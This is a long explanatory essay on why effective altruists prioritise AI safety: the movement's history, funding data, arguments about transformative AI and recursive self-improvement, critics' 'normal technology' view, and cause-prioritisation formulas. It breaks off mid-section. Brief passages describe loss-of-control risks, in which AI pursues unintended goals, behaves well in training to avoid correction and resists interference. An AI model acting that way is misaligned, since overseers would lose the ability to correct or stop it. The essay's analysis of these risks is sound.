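# Why effective altruists focus on AI, and whether that focus serves the public interest

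## Effective altruism and its turn to AI

Effective altruism is a movement, and a loose set of organisations, whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide where money and careers do the most good. It developed around charities for the world's poorest people, but AI safety now gets more emphasis than any other cause. AI safety here means research and policy to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it, misuse, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Academic critics have attacked this focus for years, and the Trump administration has done so since September 2026.

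### An argument about giving, and a way to act on it

Effective altruism's intellectual root is *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, a 1972 essay by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. Singer asked readers to picture a child drowning in a shallow pond. Almost everyone agrees that a passer-by should wade in, even if it muddies their clothes. Singer drew from this case the principle that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. The principle applies regardless of distance or how many other people could help, so it covers a child dying of disease on another continent as well as the one in the pond. It implies that people in rich countries should give away far more than is customary.

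That is a reason to donate, but it doesn't help people choose a charity. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which estimates how much good particular charities do. The philosopher Theodore Lechterman explained in a 2026 article in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, that existing evaluators looked at things like overheads and executive pay. GiveWell looked at results per dollar instead.

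The method puts very different programmes on one scale. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder with links to the movement. Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives a recent example of the threshold a grant must meet. Each dollar must create as much value as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, or, if the grant is for a health programme, every $100 must save a year of healthy life. GiveWell used this approach to recommend a grant for twice-yearly doses of an antibiotic for infants in Burkina Faso, after a large randomised trial in which mass treatment cut child deaths by roughly 14%.

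In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income. 80,000 Hours, named after the number of hours in a working life, began offering career advice in 2011. Its staff had to ask a broader question than GiveWell's, because someone choosing a career has to pick a problem before picking an employer. The movement therefore came to practise what its members call cause prioritisation, which means comparing whole problems, such as malaria and AI risk, to decide which deserves the next dollar or career.

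The movement has no leader or spokesperson, as AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) notes, and the Centre for Effective Altruism supports it without directing it. In *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, Moore (2026) counted more than 70 organisations that raise or direct money on its principles, and very roughly 86,000 donors. But Coefficient Giving and GiveWell account for about 80% of the money in Moore's count, so a change of mind at either one matters more than a change of mind among the members. The members are also demographically narrow. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026), with Beatrice Nolan, reported on a 2024 survey in which members' average age was 32, about 69% were men, 75% were white and 70% leaned left.

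### How AI entered

Effective altruists' worry about AI came from an online community whose members call themselves rationalists and try to reason carefully with evidence and probabilities. The community grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Many people belong to both groups, according to The Standard. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made an academic case for this worry, arguing that a machine far more capable than people would have reason to acquire resources and resist interference whatever its final goal, so its makers might get only one chance to choose that goal well.

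Ideas of this kind had been around the movement for years, but they had little money behind them until Open Philanthropy began funding them. Karnofsky had built Open Philanthropy out of GiveWell to give away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. He was at first skeptical of AI risk, and in 2012 he had published a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute. At the time, he guessed that experts had good reasons for their lack of concern, and that one of them was the difference between a tool, which answers questions and leaves people to act, and an agent, which acts by itself.

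The change came in stages. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, one of the brief studies its staff used to decide what to research further, called it plausible that AI could do many or all human cognitive tasks within the century. Grants to AI safety researchers began in 2015. In May 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the cause would be a major priority that year. He focused on "transformative AI", which he defined as AI that would bring about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition concerns AI's effects on the world and leaves open whether the system thinks like a person.

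Karnofsky gave the reasons in a companion piece, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*. He assessed the cause by the three criteria that the movement applies to any problem: how big it is, how few resources it gets and how much progress extra resources would bring. He rated AI risk extremely high on importance, high on neglectedness and only "reasonable" on tractability. He called it a larger bet than the foundation was making on any other area that year, though not necessarily in dollars.

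That September, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky told readers of Open Philanthropy's blog that he had once seen AI risk as a "strange preoccupation" of the movement, but now thought its members had been early to notice something important. Getting to know machine learning researchers and seeing how they received Bostrom's book had helped change his mind. The admission is striking because he had co-founded an organisation known for demanding hard evidence, and no randomised trial could test a claim about machines that did not exist. He was relying on his own judgement and that of people he had come to trust.

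Longtermism, which developed alongside these events, is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it. If future people count, an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, outweighs almost anything else. In The New York Times' *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky*, Klein explained the shift from proven charities to AI by saying that if we give weight to all the people who might one day exist, even a small cut in the chance of extinction becomes enormously valuable. In 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, the organization's staff recalled that in 2009 the scale of global poverty had shocked them, since work on it could do over 100 times as much good as work on social issues in rich countries. Having found one gap that large,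 they looked for others, starting with factory farming, and by 2016 they ranked AI at the top.

Some members also changed their priorities. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* records that 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. Of these, 57% had left global poverty and 54% had moved to the long-term future and catastrophic risks.

The movement's growth stopped when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the movement's best-known donor and said he had gone into finance to make a fortune he could give away. A jury later convicted him of fraud, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The movement lost a fortune it had expected to receive and much of its reputation. According to AFP, several hard years followed before Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective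 Altruism, said in late 2026 that "we're on an up right now".

AI had changed most in the meantime. ChatGPT was released in the same month that FTX collapsed. Alexander Berger came from the global health side of Coefficient Giving and had doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. In the organisation's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he wrote that every year he had half expected progress to slow, and it had not. He added in a footnote that bubbles also form when people extrapolate from recent gains.

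### 80,000 Hours narrows its focus

In spring 2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) announced on the movement's online forum that it would put its new effort into helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The announcement did not define AGI, which roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The organisation gave three main reasons. It thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also thought that laws and norms for AGI were still unsettled and could be influenced, and that it was well placed to bring more people into the work before they were settled.

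80,000 Hours kept its ranking of problems but changed how it used staff time. It would keep its old articles online but expected to publish no new ones on subjects unrelated to AGI. It would set a higher standard for listing roles outside AI on its job board, and its researchers would do "little to no investigation" of other careers. It would judge new work by how much it helped AI go well, which left room for some work on pandemics. The organisation conceded that other causes would become more neglected as a result, and that its bet might turn out to be wrong.

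A forum member named Rocky made the fullest objection. Rocky wanted the AI project to launch under a separate name and at least a lean version of the old advice service to be kept running, because a small newcomer would struggle to match the refinement, trust and search rankings that the service had built up over thirteen years. Rocky added that people who doubted the AI timelines would lose a route into other causes. Rocky also argued that if transformative AI is five years away, specialists in nuclear war and pandemics need to be doing their best work now, whether or not they accept that timeline.

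80,000 Hours replied that a separate site was still possible, but that it was deciding how to use its existing staff and website, and the website did not convey the urgency its staff felt. It acknowledged that a narrower focus might lose its traditional audience, which could even reduce its effect on AI. Other members of the movement complained that nobody had consulted them. Some preferred the openness, because the movement's most influential people had favoured AI for years and newcomers could now see this before they joined.

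Rocky's point about replacement seems the stronger of the two. 80,000 Hours could name other career services, such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers, but none has its reach. Nor does any rival service make up for the loss of a place where many people first learned to compare causes for themselves. A newcomer to a site about AI careers is likely to see AI presented as the cause to work on before considering how to choose one.

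The timing has since become less certain. Until the end of January 2026, 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) referred to "AGI by 2030". The text now reads "within the next decade", and according to a footnote, the organisation puts more probability on 2030 to 2035 than on the years before 2030, with less than half on either period. The strategy did not change. A later date need not overturn it, since ten years is still short for building a field of research, but it weakens the case for dropping everything else. The movement's leading organisations agree more on prioritising AI than on how soon transformative AI will arrive. At Coefficient Giving, by contrast, the head of AI grantmaking had come to expect it sooner than before.

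### Money, careers and opinion

Robinson says it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety. He acknowledged to AFP that AI safety gets the most emphasis, but said that for many years "global health and development gets much more money than AI".

He is clearly right about 2024, when GiveWell directed $397 million. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the funder's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) at $168 million.

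Global health's lead over AI was smaller in 2025. Moore, who works at Giving What We Can, estimates that the organisations in his count directed about $2 billion. Half of it, roughly $1 billion, went to global health, and about 30%, or $600 million, went to global catastrophic risks, up from 20% the year before. The $600 million includes work on pandemics as well as AI, but Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million to AI, so global health received between 1.7 and 2.8 times as much as AI. Moore calls the split a rough look and made it with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Coefficient Giving itself gave more to catastrophic risks (about 50%) than to global health (35%), and its spending on AI alone nearly equalled its spending on global health.

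In 2026 both sums jumped. Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, about six times the 2024 figure. In August alone it committed $352 million to these areas, more than in all of 2025. It has also given its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, to Resolution, a new research organisation. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 allocation for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, nearly doubling what it had committed to them over the previous decade. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell expected its total grants for the year to approach or exceed $1 billion, up from $418 million in 2025. Adding these two global health figures together would count some money twice, because much of what GiveWell grants comes from Coefficient Giving.

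"Much more" therefore describes the past better than the present. Global health may still receive more than AI in 2026 when all donors are counted, but the largest funder now gives the two causes nearly equal amounts. That balance may shift, because Coefficient Giving describes its billion for GiveWell as a one-off surge but plans to keep expanding its AI work for as long as it finds opportunities worth backing.

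Expectations about AI also partly explain the surge in health spending. Coefficient Giving is spending more mainly because it expects much more money from donors in the coming years, and Berger's letter connects this expected giving to the AI boom. The funder admits in *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) that this money depends on "some extremely volatile assets" and could turn out to be low or zero. A secondary reason is that AI, if all goes well, might make the world so much richer that aid would be less necessary later, which favours spending sooner.

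Older figures broadly support Robinson, though the funding records are poor. *Historical EA funding data* (2022) put global health funding at about $400 million for 2021 and called that total surprisingly low, since GiveWell itself had reported over $500 million. A commenter on *How are resources in EA allocated across issues* took estimates for 2023 as clear evidence that the movement's funding was centered on global health. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) at first concluded that AI was squeezing out global health, then withdrew some of its conclusions after readers supplied missing data. One reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy's public database might be missing up to half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Another noted that many funders support the same health charities without any tie to effective altruism, so which money to count is a matter of taste that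 better records will not settle.

Spending is also a poor measure of the movement's attention. Global health can absorb a lot of money with little work from the movement's own members. Coefficient Giving gives this as one reason for directing so much through GiveWell, whose recommended programmes deliver vaccines and medicines directly and expand more easily than research or advocacy. AI safety money goes mainly to salaries and computing, so a dollar spent there is much more likely to fund a member's career than a dollar spent on global health.

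There seems to be no full count of careers by cause, but the available evidence suggests a shift towards AI. The movement's main career service now concentrates on it. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, had five fellows in its first cohort, after a $250,000 grant in 2019. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. MATS reports, as cited by Coefficient Giving, that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The movement appears to have nothing on that scale for careers in, say, malaria control, although established public health institutions train people for that.

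Effective altruists are more divided over which causes to prioritize than either their critics or the 80,000 Hours announcement would suggest. In the 2024 round of a survey of the movement's members, about 1,850 people rated how much priority each cause should get. AI risks and global health tied for first place on average, with about 70% of respondents rating each a top or near-top priority. Slightly more people gave the very top rating to AI (35%) than to global health (30%), followed by animal welfare (21%) and biosecurity (15%). When asked to divide the movement's resources, respondents gave about 37% to people in the near term, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to animals in the near term.

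The averages combine groups with different priorities. Highly engaged respondents would give 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to people in the near term, while less engaged respondents would give 29.7% and 45.8%. *EA Survey Cause Prioritization* reports the same pattern for the 2022 round. Among the highly engaged, 47% gave their highest rating only to a longtermist cause and 13% only to a near-term one, while the less engaged leaned slightly towards the near term. The percentages are not precise, because people choose whether to answer these surveys, but the direction has been steady. The difference matters because the highly engaged are the most likely to run the organisations and make the grants. It could mean that people who study the arguments longest find them convincing, or that people who are not convinced drift away, and the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

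### What "the public interest" can mean

Whether the focus on AI serves the public interest depends on what that phrase means, and people who argue about effective altruism use it in at least three ways.

Serving the public interest can mean better outcomes for people at large. By this standard, a billion dollars for AI safety serves the public if it prevents more harm than it would have prevented elsewhere, whatever the donors' motives. The relevant evidence concerns the size of the risk, the results of the research and the causes that lost out on the money.

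Serving the public interest can also mean making decisions free of private gain. That depends on who pays the researchers and advocates, who owns shares in AI companies, and whether anyone profits from the rules they recommend. Evidence of a conflict of interest is a reason to check a judgement, but it does not prove the judgement wrong, because a company can do the public some good while enriching itself. Nor does the absence of a conflict guarantee a good decision, since a donor with nothing to gain can still waste large sums.

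The public interest can also mean decisions that the public would endorse if people knew about them and had a say. Evidence of this can come from polls, votes, open debate and how candid the funders have been about what they are paying for. Most people have never heard of the foundation that is spending a billion dollars a year on the future of AI. Some might be grateful for its work, but others might question its authority to do it, and even a perfect record of preventing harm would not address that objection.

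## The argument that AI may be the most consequential technology of the century

The argument has three premises: AI could eventually do most intellectual work, including scientific research; automated research could speed up progress in AI and other fields; and this could happen within decades. Karnofsky made the case in 2016 and again at greater length in 2021. MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse published a newer version in 2025, when AI systems could already do some of what Karnofsky had only imagined.

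### What AI would have to do

Karnofsky's basic definition of transformative AI compares it with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which is little help in judging a particular system. The same 2016 post adds a more detailed definition, which AI could meet in any of three ways. It could do, without help, everything that human scientists do to develop a technology that brings about a transition on the scale of those revolutions. It could do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of all wages, at about the cost of human workers. Or it could take the form of surveillance or weaponry powerful enough to drive such a transition by itself.

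None of these requires a machine that matches people at everything. A system that designed excellent experiments but couldn't hold a conversation might be enough. The premise is easier to defend than a prediction of humanlike AI because it can come true in more ways. The threshold is still very high. AI could create a huge industry and put many people out of work without meeting it. Open Philanthropy later published a note clarifying that by "transformative" it meant a much larger change than people usually do.

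### How research could speed itself up

In *The "most important century" blog post series* (Cold Takes, 2021), Karnofsky explained why automated research would matter so much. For most of history, he argued, more food meant more people, more people had more ideas, and some of those ideas produced more food. The loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when population growth levelled off and extra resources made people richer instead of more numerous. AI that could do research would restore the loop, because a richer society could build more AI researchers. Standard growth models then imply that productivity becomes infinite this century. Something would stop it before then, but growth could still become extremely fast.

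*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower loop within AI research. Researchers find a more efficient way to train AI models, so the same computing power produces a more capable model. That model helps them find the next improvement sooner, and the cycle repeats. Writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the economists noted that people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from a little of this feedback to complete automation. The economists therefore ask, more precisely, whether progress would keep getting faster even if companies stopped adding staff and computing power.

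Suppose that training becomes 1% more efficient. Let *a* be the percentage by which this directly changes the rate of new improvements. It can be small, because researchers use up the easy ideas first. Let *c* be the percentage by which the models' capabilities rise, and *b* the percentage increase in the rate of new improvements for each 1% gain in capabilities. Progress accelerates by itself if

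*a* + (*b* × *c*) > 1

If the sum is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant exponential rate, and if it is less than 1, growth slows. In industries from farming to semiconductors, *a* is well below 1, which is why they need ever more research to keep progressing at the same rate. The help that AI gives to AI research, *b* × *c*, would have to make up the difference.

Automating all AI research would not guarantee an "intelligence explosion", although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to one. Progress would slow if improvements became harder to find faster than the machines became better at finding them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives an example in which the first digital researchers double the performance of the next generation, that generation manages only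 a 1.5-fold gain, and progress fades after a brief burst. MacAskill and Moorhouse still put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even, because estimates from several areas of software suggest that doubling research effort more than doubles performance.

Bottlenecks could also stop the loop. Suppose that two steps in training each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step needed no computing power at all, training would be only twice as efficient. Testing new ideas also takes computing power. High-quality data could run short, as could human judgement about which experiments are worth running, if AI lacks it. Some obstacles are political. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Revenue from better models can pay for more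 chips and data, but adding them takes longer than improving software.

Even if the loop works, it could change less than people expect. AI might become very good at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run faster, while improving slowly at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues think such narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration.

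MacAskill and Moorhouse think that technology could advance by a century in ten years even without the software loop. They estimate that AI research effort is growing at least 25-fold a year, because the computing power for running models grows about 2.5-fold and each unit of it does about ten times as much work. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. Once AI research effort matches that of humans, they expect it to grow fivefold a year on conservative assumptions, or ten-millionfold over a decade. They calculate that a century of progress in a decade needs roughly a thousandfold increase, which they raise to ten-thousandfold to allow for physical experiments and equipment.

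That margin looks enormous, but it depends on AI's thinking substituting well for the rest of research. A million more analysts would not make a five-year drug trial much shorter. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could advance rapidly, and that AI could design much better experiments elsewhere. This is plausible for those fields, but the tenfold allowance for everything physical is a guess. Growth rates are also weak evidence of when AI will be able to do a researcher's whole job.

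To show why speed would matter in itself, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The Manhattan Project would begin three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. People would still think at their usual speed while technology moved ten times as fast.

### When it could happen

In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. He was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put it at 1% or more. He gave little weight to surveys of AI researchers, whose answers he considered mostly off the cuff, and more to long discussions with three friends in the field: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He acknowledged that the three weren't a representative sample. Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic, where Karnofsky now works, as the podcast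 *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)* notes.

By 2021 he thought that AI able to automate science and technology was more likely than not this century. One of Open Philanthropy's methods compared AI models with the human brain. By that comparison, no model at the time did even 1% as much computation as a brain, but training brain-sized models on extremely difficult tasks would be affordable by 2100. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match human research effort within two decades, and could do so within one. In May 2026 Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor autonomously.

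Forecasters outside the companies tend to expect a slower change. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) in 2047. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so AI could be transformative in Karnofsky's sense well before then. A date of 2050 is also "within decades", so it is compatible with the argument's last premise.

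### Importance, danger and influence

If all three premises are true, AI will matter a great deal. The claims that AI could be catastrophic and that action now can change the result each need separate support, though people often infer them from AI's importance alone. Karnofsky wrote in the full version of his Cold Takes series that it was "very unclear" whether the change would be good or bad.

The best-known route to catastrophe is loss of control. AI systems might pursue goals that their makers did not intend, behave well in training to avoid correction, and act on those goals once people could no longer stop them. Developers now rely heavily on people to spot bad behaviour, which becomes harder as AI does work that people can't follow. People could also misuse AI that follows their instructions, for example to create a lethal pathogen or a swarm of insect-sized armed drones. Finally,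 AI could concentrate power in a few hands. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and an automated army would remove that check.

The claim that acting now can improve the outcome has the least support. Karnofsky ended his series with a "Call to Vigilance" instead of a call to action, because many steps could make things better or worse and it's hard to say which. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more confident. They accept that people could leave some problems to future AI advisers, but argue that other problems will arrive before the advisers do. They also argue that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. They would spread data centres and key parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and start designing laws for new areas, such as claims to resources in space.

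Such steps may be sensible, but nobody can yet show that they would work. How much money AI should get also depends on its neglectedness and tractability, as well as its importance.

### The evidence in 2026

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time. That length was 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, it was at least 16 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse had extrapolated from a doubling time of seven months, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024.

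METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A model with a 16-hour horizon would still fail half of the tasks of that length, and most jobs are less self-contained than the tests, so such a horizon doesn't mean that the model can replace a worker for two days.

AI companies also publish figures about their own research. Outsiders can't easily check them, and some critics dismiss such claims as marketing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how the company moved from people writing code by hand to AI agents writing whole files. Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding agent, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a news report on the company's account. Code output per person is eight times as high.

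In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. At OpenAI, the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 a day in late August, according to a company chart reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026).

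All these figures measure code, tasks or spending, which matter here only if they lead to better AI sooner. Anthropic has not reported a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. An eightfold increase in code without a reported doubling of progress fits the argument about bottlenecks, because writing code is only part of developing AI.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. They estimate that for the loop to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if that upgrade alone made its research about 15% more productive.

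The actual gain seems to be smaller than 15% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when coding agents had no clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers said in a later survey that Claude makes them four times as productive, which is about 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, they would be more than nine times as productive. The economists think even fourfold is very likely too high.

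But this result is fragile. The 15% threshold comes partly from an estimate that training becomes three times as efficient each year. The economists also list a newer estimate of tenfold, which lowers the threshold in their formula to about 7%, below the 9% figure. An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise, and the economists think the gain per point is probably increasing. On the other hand, the threshold should be higher if total research effort is growing faster than they assumed, and OpenAI says that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months.

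Two of the economists wrote in a note for METR that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration", because they did not see overwhelming evidence for any of the ways it might fizzle out. That seems right. The data do not show a self-sustaining acceleration today, but they are too poor to rule out one starting soon.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case against this picture in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think AI is important and class it with electricity, the car and the internet, as Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. But they expect its economic and social effects to take decades, because several slow steps separate a new capability from a change in how people live. Researchers invent a method, companies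 turn it into products, people decide to use them, and then organisations, laws and habits adapt.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives examples of the delay. Hardly anyone was using ChatGPT's more powerful "thinking" models nearly a year after their release. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. The feedback loop also matters less on this view than it does to effective altruists, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, and the system can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, even if a model rewrites its own code, a hospital still has to change its procedures to use it.

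Business surveys support them so far. In a survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) also criticise writers who write as if AGI will remove the slowness of human institutions and leave only progress.

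*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, whose AI 2027 scenario describes rapid progress to superintelligence, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. The slow-diffusion argument is weaker inside AI companies. Anthropic handed most of its coding to Claude in little more than a year, without having to wait for customers or regulators. Using AI to speed up AI research requires only this kind of adoption. Someone using AI to build a weapon wouldn't have to wait for the rest of the economy either.

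In a separate argument about safety, Narayanan and Kapoor say that people can keep AI under control without first ensuring that it has the right goals, and that such control doesn't seem particularly hard to achieve. Against misuse, they favour many layers of defence across society. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading is brittle because such attempts rely on a single chokepoint. They acknowledge that many readers accept their economic argument but not their view of safety. That position is reasonable, since slow change in the labour market is no evidence that a dangerous system would be easy to contain.

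### What would separate the two views

New benchmark records will not settle this disagreement, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. They wrote in 2025 that disappointment with GPT-5 shouldn't make anyone more sympathetic to their view, nor should a breakthrough the next day make anyone less so. The delay between a new capability and its effects is better evidence. The slow-diffusion view would look wrong if executives who now report no impact reported large gains within a year or two of a major advance, while several more years of impressive models and small effects would support it.

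Narayanan and Kapoor have also made the testable predictions that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion already looks doubtful. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. But people may be glad to give to charity, so this does not quite test whether AI can persuade them to act against their own interests.

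The most useful evidence about the research loop would be whether AI progress speeds up without faster growth in staff or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomised trials within AI companies to measure how much each gain in capability adds to research productivity. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The calculation also needs to include what companies spend on running AI for their own research, but the economists found no public data on this.

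## From "AI matters" to "AI comes first"

An extra dollar spent on an enormous problem can still do less good than it would elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health. Few institutes work on its causes, but many scientists think the problem is very hard to solve. To justify putting AI first, effective altruists have to show that an extra dollar or year of work does more good on AI than on other problems.

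### A formula for priorities

Karnofsky developed the three tests of importance, tractability and neglectedness around 2013, according to EA Forum's *ITN framework*. In late 2014 the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt turned them into a formula, which 80,000 Hours adopted, with importance renamed "scale". Each factor is a ratio:

- scale = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
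- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three cancels the percentages and gives the good done per extra dollar. Suppose that solving a problem would save a million lives, that 1% more resources would solve 0.1% of it, and that it now gets $100 million a year. An extra $1 million is a 1% increase, so it would save 1,000 lives, at $1,000 each.

Problems differ by factors of thousands, so 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two more points mean ten times as much, then adds the scores. To do this, it has to weigh very different kinds of good against each other. Cutting the risk of extinction by 1% gets the same score as saving a billion years of healthy life every year. 80,000 Hours calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain, and says that its scores for scale take a longtermist view. Much of AI's lead over malaria therefore comes from a moral judgement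 built into the formula.

*Against neglectedness*, an essay by a member of the movement, objects that the formula is empty because its middle terms cancel. Any other quantities could take their place, and the result would still be "good done per dollar". That is true, but 80,000 Hours uses these factors because people can estimate them one at a time more easily than the whole. Those estimates are still guesses, so any errors in them carry through to the result.

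### Why the next dollar buys less

People tend to take the best opportunities first, so extra money achieves less as a field grows. 80,000 Hours assumes that returns are roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of resources produces the same amount of progress. If a field spends *R* dollars, its total progress is *k* × log *R* plus a constant, where *k* depends on the field, and the next dollar adds about *k* ÷ *R*.

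By this rule, if Coefficient Giving's AI commitments grow sixfold, from $168 million in 2024 to an expected $1 billion in 2026, the next dollar will do about a sixth as much good as it did in 2024, other things equal. Dollars added earlier in the expansion do more good than the last one, so the average added dollar does a little over a third as much good as the first.

Strictly, the rule applies to the whole field's spending, not one funder's. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives estimates for individual funders that add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026, with some double counting. On those figures, spending roughly tripled in a year, so by the rule the value of an additional dollar fell by about two thirds.

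Cotton-Barratt offers some evidence for the logarithmic rule. US spending on drug development has grown exponentially while the number of new drugs approved has grown roughly linearly, as the rule predicts. But he expects the rule to fail at the very start of a field, when returns may be higher. He cites a study of scientific contributors that found logarithmic returns in mature fields and square-root returns in young ones. If AI safety is still young enough for the square-root pattern, a sixfold rise in spending divides the value of the next dollar by about 2.4 instead of six.

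*Against neglectedness* raises a more basic doubt, that later contributions might matter as much as early ones. Some problems, such as developing a vaccine, yield almost no benefit until they are fully solved, and making a superintelligent machine safe might be one of them. Cotton-Barratt's work partly answers this doubt. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of effort may add about the same chance of solving it, so the *expected* returns are logarithmic even if the actual ones arrive all at once.

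Money and people also need to be considered separately. In a reply to the same essay, 80,000 Hours suggested measuring a field's effective resources as the square root of its funding times the square root of its talent. If returns are logarithmic, a sixfold rise in funding then cuts the value of the next dollar to a sixth but doesn't change the value of the next worker. This fits Coefficient Giving's statement that staff time limits its work more than money does.

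### Has the problem grown as fast as the money?

"Other things equal" is a large assumption, because AI has changed a great deal since 2024. If extra work now reduces the danger six times as much as it did then, the next dollar is worth as much as before.

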